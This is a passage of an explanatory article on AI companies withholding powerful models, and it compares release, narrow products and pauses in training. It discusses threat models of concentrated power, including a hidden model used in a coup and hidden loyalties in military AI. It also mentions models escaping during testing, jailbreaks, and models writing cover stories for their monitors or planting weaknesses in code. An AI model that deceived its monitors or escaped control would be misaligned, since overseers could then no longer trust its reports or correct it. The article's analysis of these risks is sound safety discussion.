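The public knows this about OpenAI because the company chose to publish it. Outsiders normally follow progress by testing each new release, or by counting chips and data centres. They could no longer test new models if companies kept them internal permanently. Stix and colleagues point out that counting chips and data centres would also miss any gains that come from better software, which needs no new buildings. The reports that California and New York require could provide some of the missing information, though the companies write them.

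A company that withholds a model can therefore look restrained while it speeds up. In August, an AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic's rivals slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach AGI (AI about as capable as people across most work).

Financial incentives could lead a company either to release its most capable model or to keep it internal. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and Anthropic has since done so. A company with shareholders has a reason to sell its best product. But Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to replace AI researchers could be worth more to its developer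 than the revenue from selling access. In that case, a company would want to keep the model internal even if it were safe to release.

### Who would control the models?

After Mills's story appeared, the Tennessee Holler, a progressive news account, asked why companies should keep power and funding for models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also quotes Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" for Congress to delay action until next year. If a model is good enough at hacking, persuasion or planning to be dangerous in public, whoever controls the only copies has sole use of those abilities.

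Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could become political power, one gradual and one deliberate. In the gradual version, which nobody has to plan, a government comes to depend on a company's models for intelligence or defence, and the company's advice becomes hard to refuse. In the deliberate version, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model and use it against an elected government. A coup normally needs many people, some of whom may refuse or talk, but an AI system could do much of their work. Their report draws on research by Davidson, Finnveden and colleagues to list possible methods, including hidden loyalties in military AI systems and hacking into automated weapons.

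For the deliberate scenario to happen, which Stix and colleagues present as hypothetical, the AI has to exceed top human experts at several strategic tasks, the armed forces have to rely on it heavily, and both the rest of the company and the government have to be unable to notice in time. The gradual scenario requires much less, and a mild form of it already exists in cybersecurity. Axios observed in June that competitive advantage there now comes partly from access to models, as well as from talent and data.

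Restricting access, the usual remedy for misuse, makes this danger worse. Cutting an access list from 5,000 people to 20 reduces the number who might abuse the model, but also the number who might see a colleague or an executive abusing it. A safer arrangement would separate the people who use the model from those who can read its logs, and give enough people access to the logs that no executive could quietly dismiss them all.

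General release would only partly solve the problem. Rivals, journalists and governments would learn what the model can do and could use it themselves, but the developer would probably still have far more computing power and could run many more copies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and that no single company should emerge as the winner. Several companies with equally strong hidden models might restrain one another, though everyone else would still depend on them.

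People who favour open models want much wider access than that. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that they consider wider access essential for competition and science, and that companies with closed models stand to gain from restrictions on open ones. That commercial interest is a reason not to let the companies alone decide which models the public may have, though it doesn't make their safety warnings wrong.

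Stix and colleagues recommend that each developer have a team supervise internal deployment and a board oversee the decisions, and that access be tiered by need. They also want developers to tell government agencies what their internal models can do. A board that the company appoints is a weak check on the company's chief executive, so the precedents they found in other industries may be more useful. For example, a US manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that it poses no unreasonable risk, then stay within the quantity and number of people exposed that it declared. A similar permit for an internal model could limit how many copies run, who uses them and for what.

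### What would the public lose?

Customers would keep the models they already have but miss the improvement that each new one brings. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* gives some idea of how much businesses want that improvement. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's frontier models and 1.4-fold for all its models, so the frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold.

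Usage is an imperfect measure of benefit, particularly when the company selling the model measures it. OpenAI compared 19 kinds of department and found a correlation of 0.34 between how much a model's test scores improved on a department's work and how fast that department's use of frontier models grew. That correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in growth (0.34² ≈ 0.12). Better models attract more use, but price, habit and marketing presumably matter as well.

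The public would also lose the scrutiny that comes with release. Embedded evaluators can replace some of it, but six people with excellent access will notice different problems than a million customers would.

Some of a model's benefits don't require releasing it. Mills points out that one of Anthropic's mathematicians has presented a proof of the 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Anyone with the mathematical training can read these proofs and build on them without using the models.

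### Can narrow products share the benefits?

Narrow products extend this idea to paying customers. Companies could offer outside access through products for work, science and other fields "without granting broader access" to the underlying model, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). Claude Security already works roughly this way, since its users never give Mythos 5 instructions directly.

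Such a product protects the public only if customers can't turn it back into a general assistant. That is hard to do with a tool that accepts a mathematical statement in a formal language and returns a proof. It is much easier with one that reads a company's email, edits its files and runs programs, even if it is sold as accounting software. Customers will keep asking for more features, and each new one increases what someone could do with a jailbreak. The developer would have to test the finished product for misuse again each time it added a feature.

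The product's output also has to be safe to use when nobody fully trusts the model that made it. Mathematics suits this well because a simple program can check every step of a formal proof, however strange the model's reasoning was. Most other work is harder to check. A drug design may take years of trials to test, and a large piece of software may contain a deliberate weakness that no reviewer spots. If the most advanced models do write cover stories for their monitors, customers can't rely on a model's explanation of its own work. Narrow products would therefore be safest where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. They would be least suitable for open-ended work inside other companies, which would probably bring in most of the revenue.

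Even a well-designed product doesn't limit the model's other uses. Business Today's *Stop training new models* notes researchers' warnings that internal testing and use also carry risks. A company could sell customers a theorem-proving product while using the same hidden model to design its successor. It would also decide which fields got a product, at what price, and whether to compete in those fields itself. Narrow products would be a real compromise only if someone outside the company examined the full model and what staff use it for, as well as the version customers see.

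### What if nobody trains the model?

Not training the model is the only one of the three options that deals with misuse, misalignment and concentration of power together. If the model doesn't exist, nobody can steal it, jailbreak it or use it in secret, and it can't escape during testing. But this option also gives up everything the model might have done, including helping researchers understand how to make later models safe.

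Neither Dario Amodei of Anthropic nor Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a permanent halt. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and says it would rather "never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future.

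Amodei's November essay describes more specific measures. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic has also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

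The waiting period targets the hidden acceleration that Stix and colleagues fear, because it applies even to models the company never releases. If each model needs its predecessor's help and training eventually takes almost no time, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is therefore too short to slow a fast cycle much, although it gives staff some time to study a model before it helps with research. Even a longer wait limits only the number of generations, so a company could respond by making each one a bigger advance or by having older models do the work in the meantime.

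OpenAI's proposal would set a limit on the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

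OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, until they can monitor them well enough. The limit would apply before staff start using a model, when the company doesn't yet have one to withhold or release. Pachocki also wants outsiders or colleagues to look for flaws in each safety case before a model's first use. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he specified neither the monitoring milestone nor who would verify it. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model learns later in training, when reinforcement learning can make it much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

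All these plans depend on what competitors do. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of self-improvement. A law could bind Google as well as Anthropic, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from newcomers. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and that the company makes others race by racing to stay at the front.

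An agreement to stop training would leave each company with the models it already has. Anthropic could keep using Model 2 to write software and generate data, and OpenAI could keep giving its unreleased models math problems. Those models would still need the same access lists, monitors and protection against theft for as long as anyone kept the weights.
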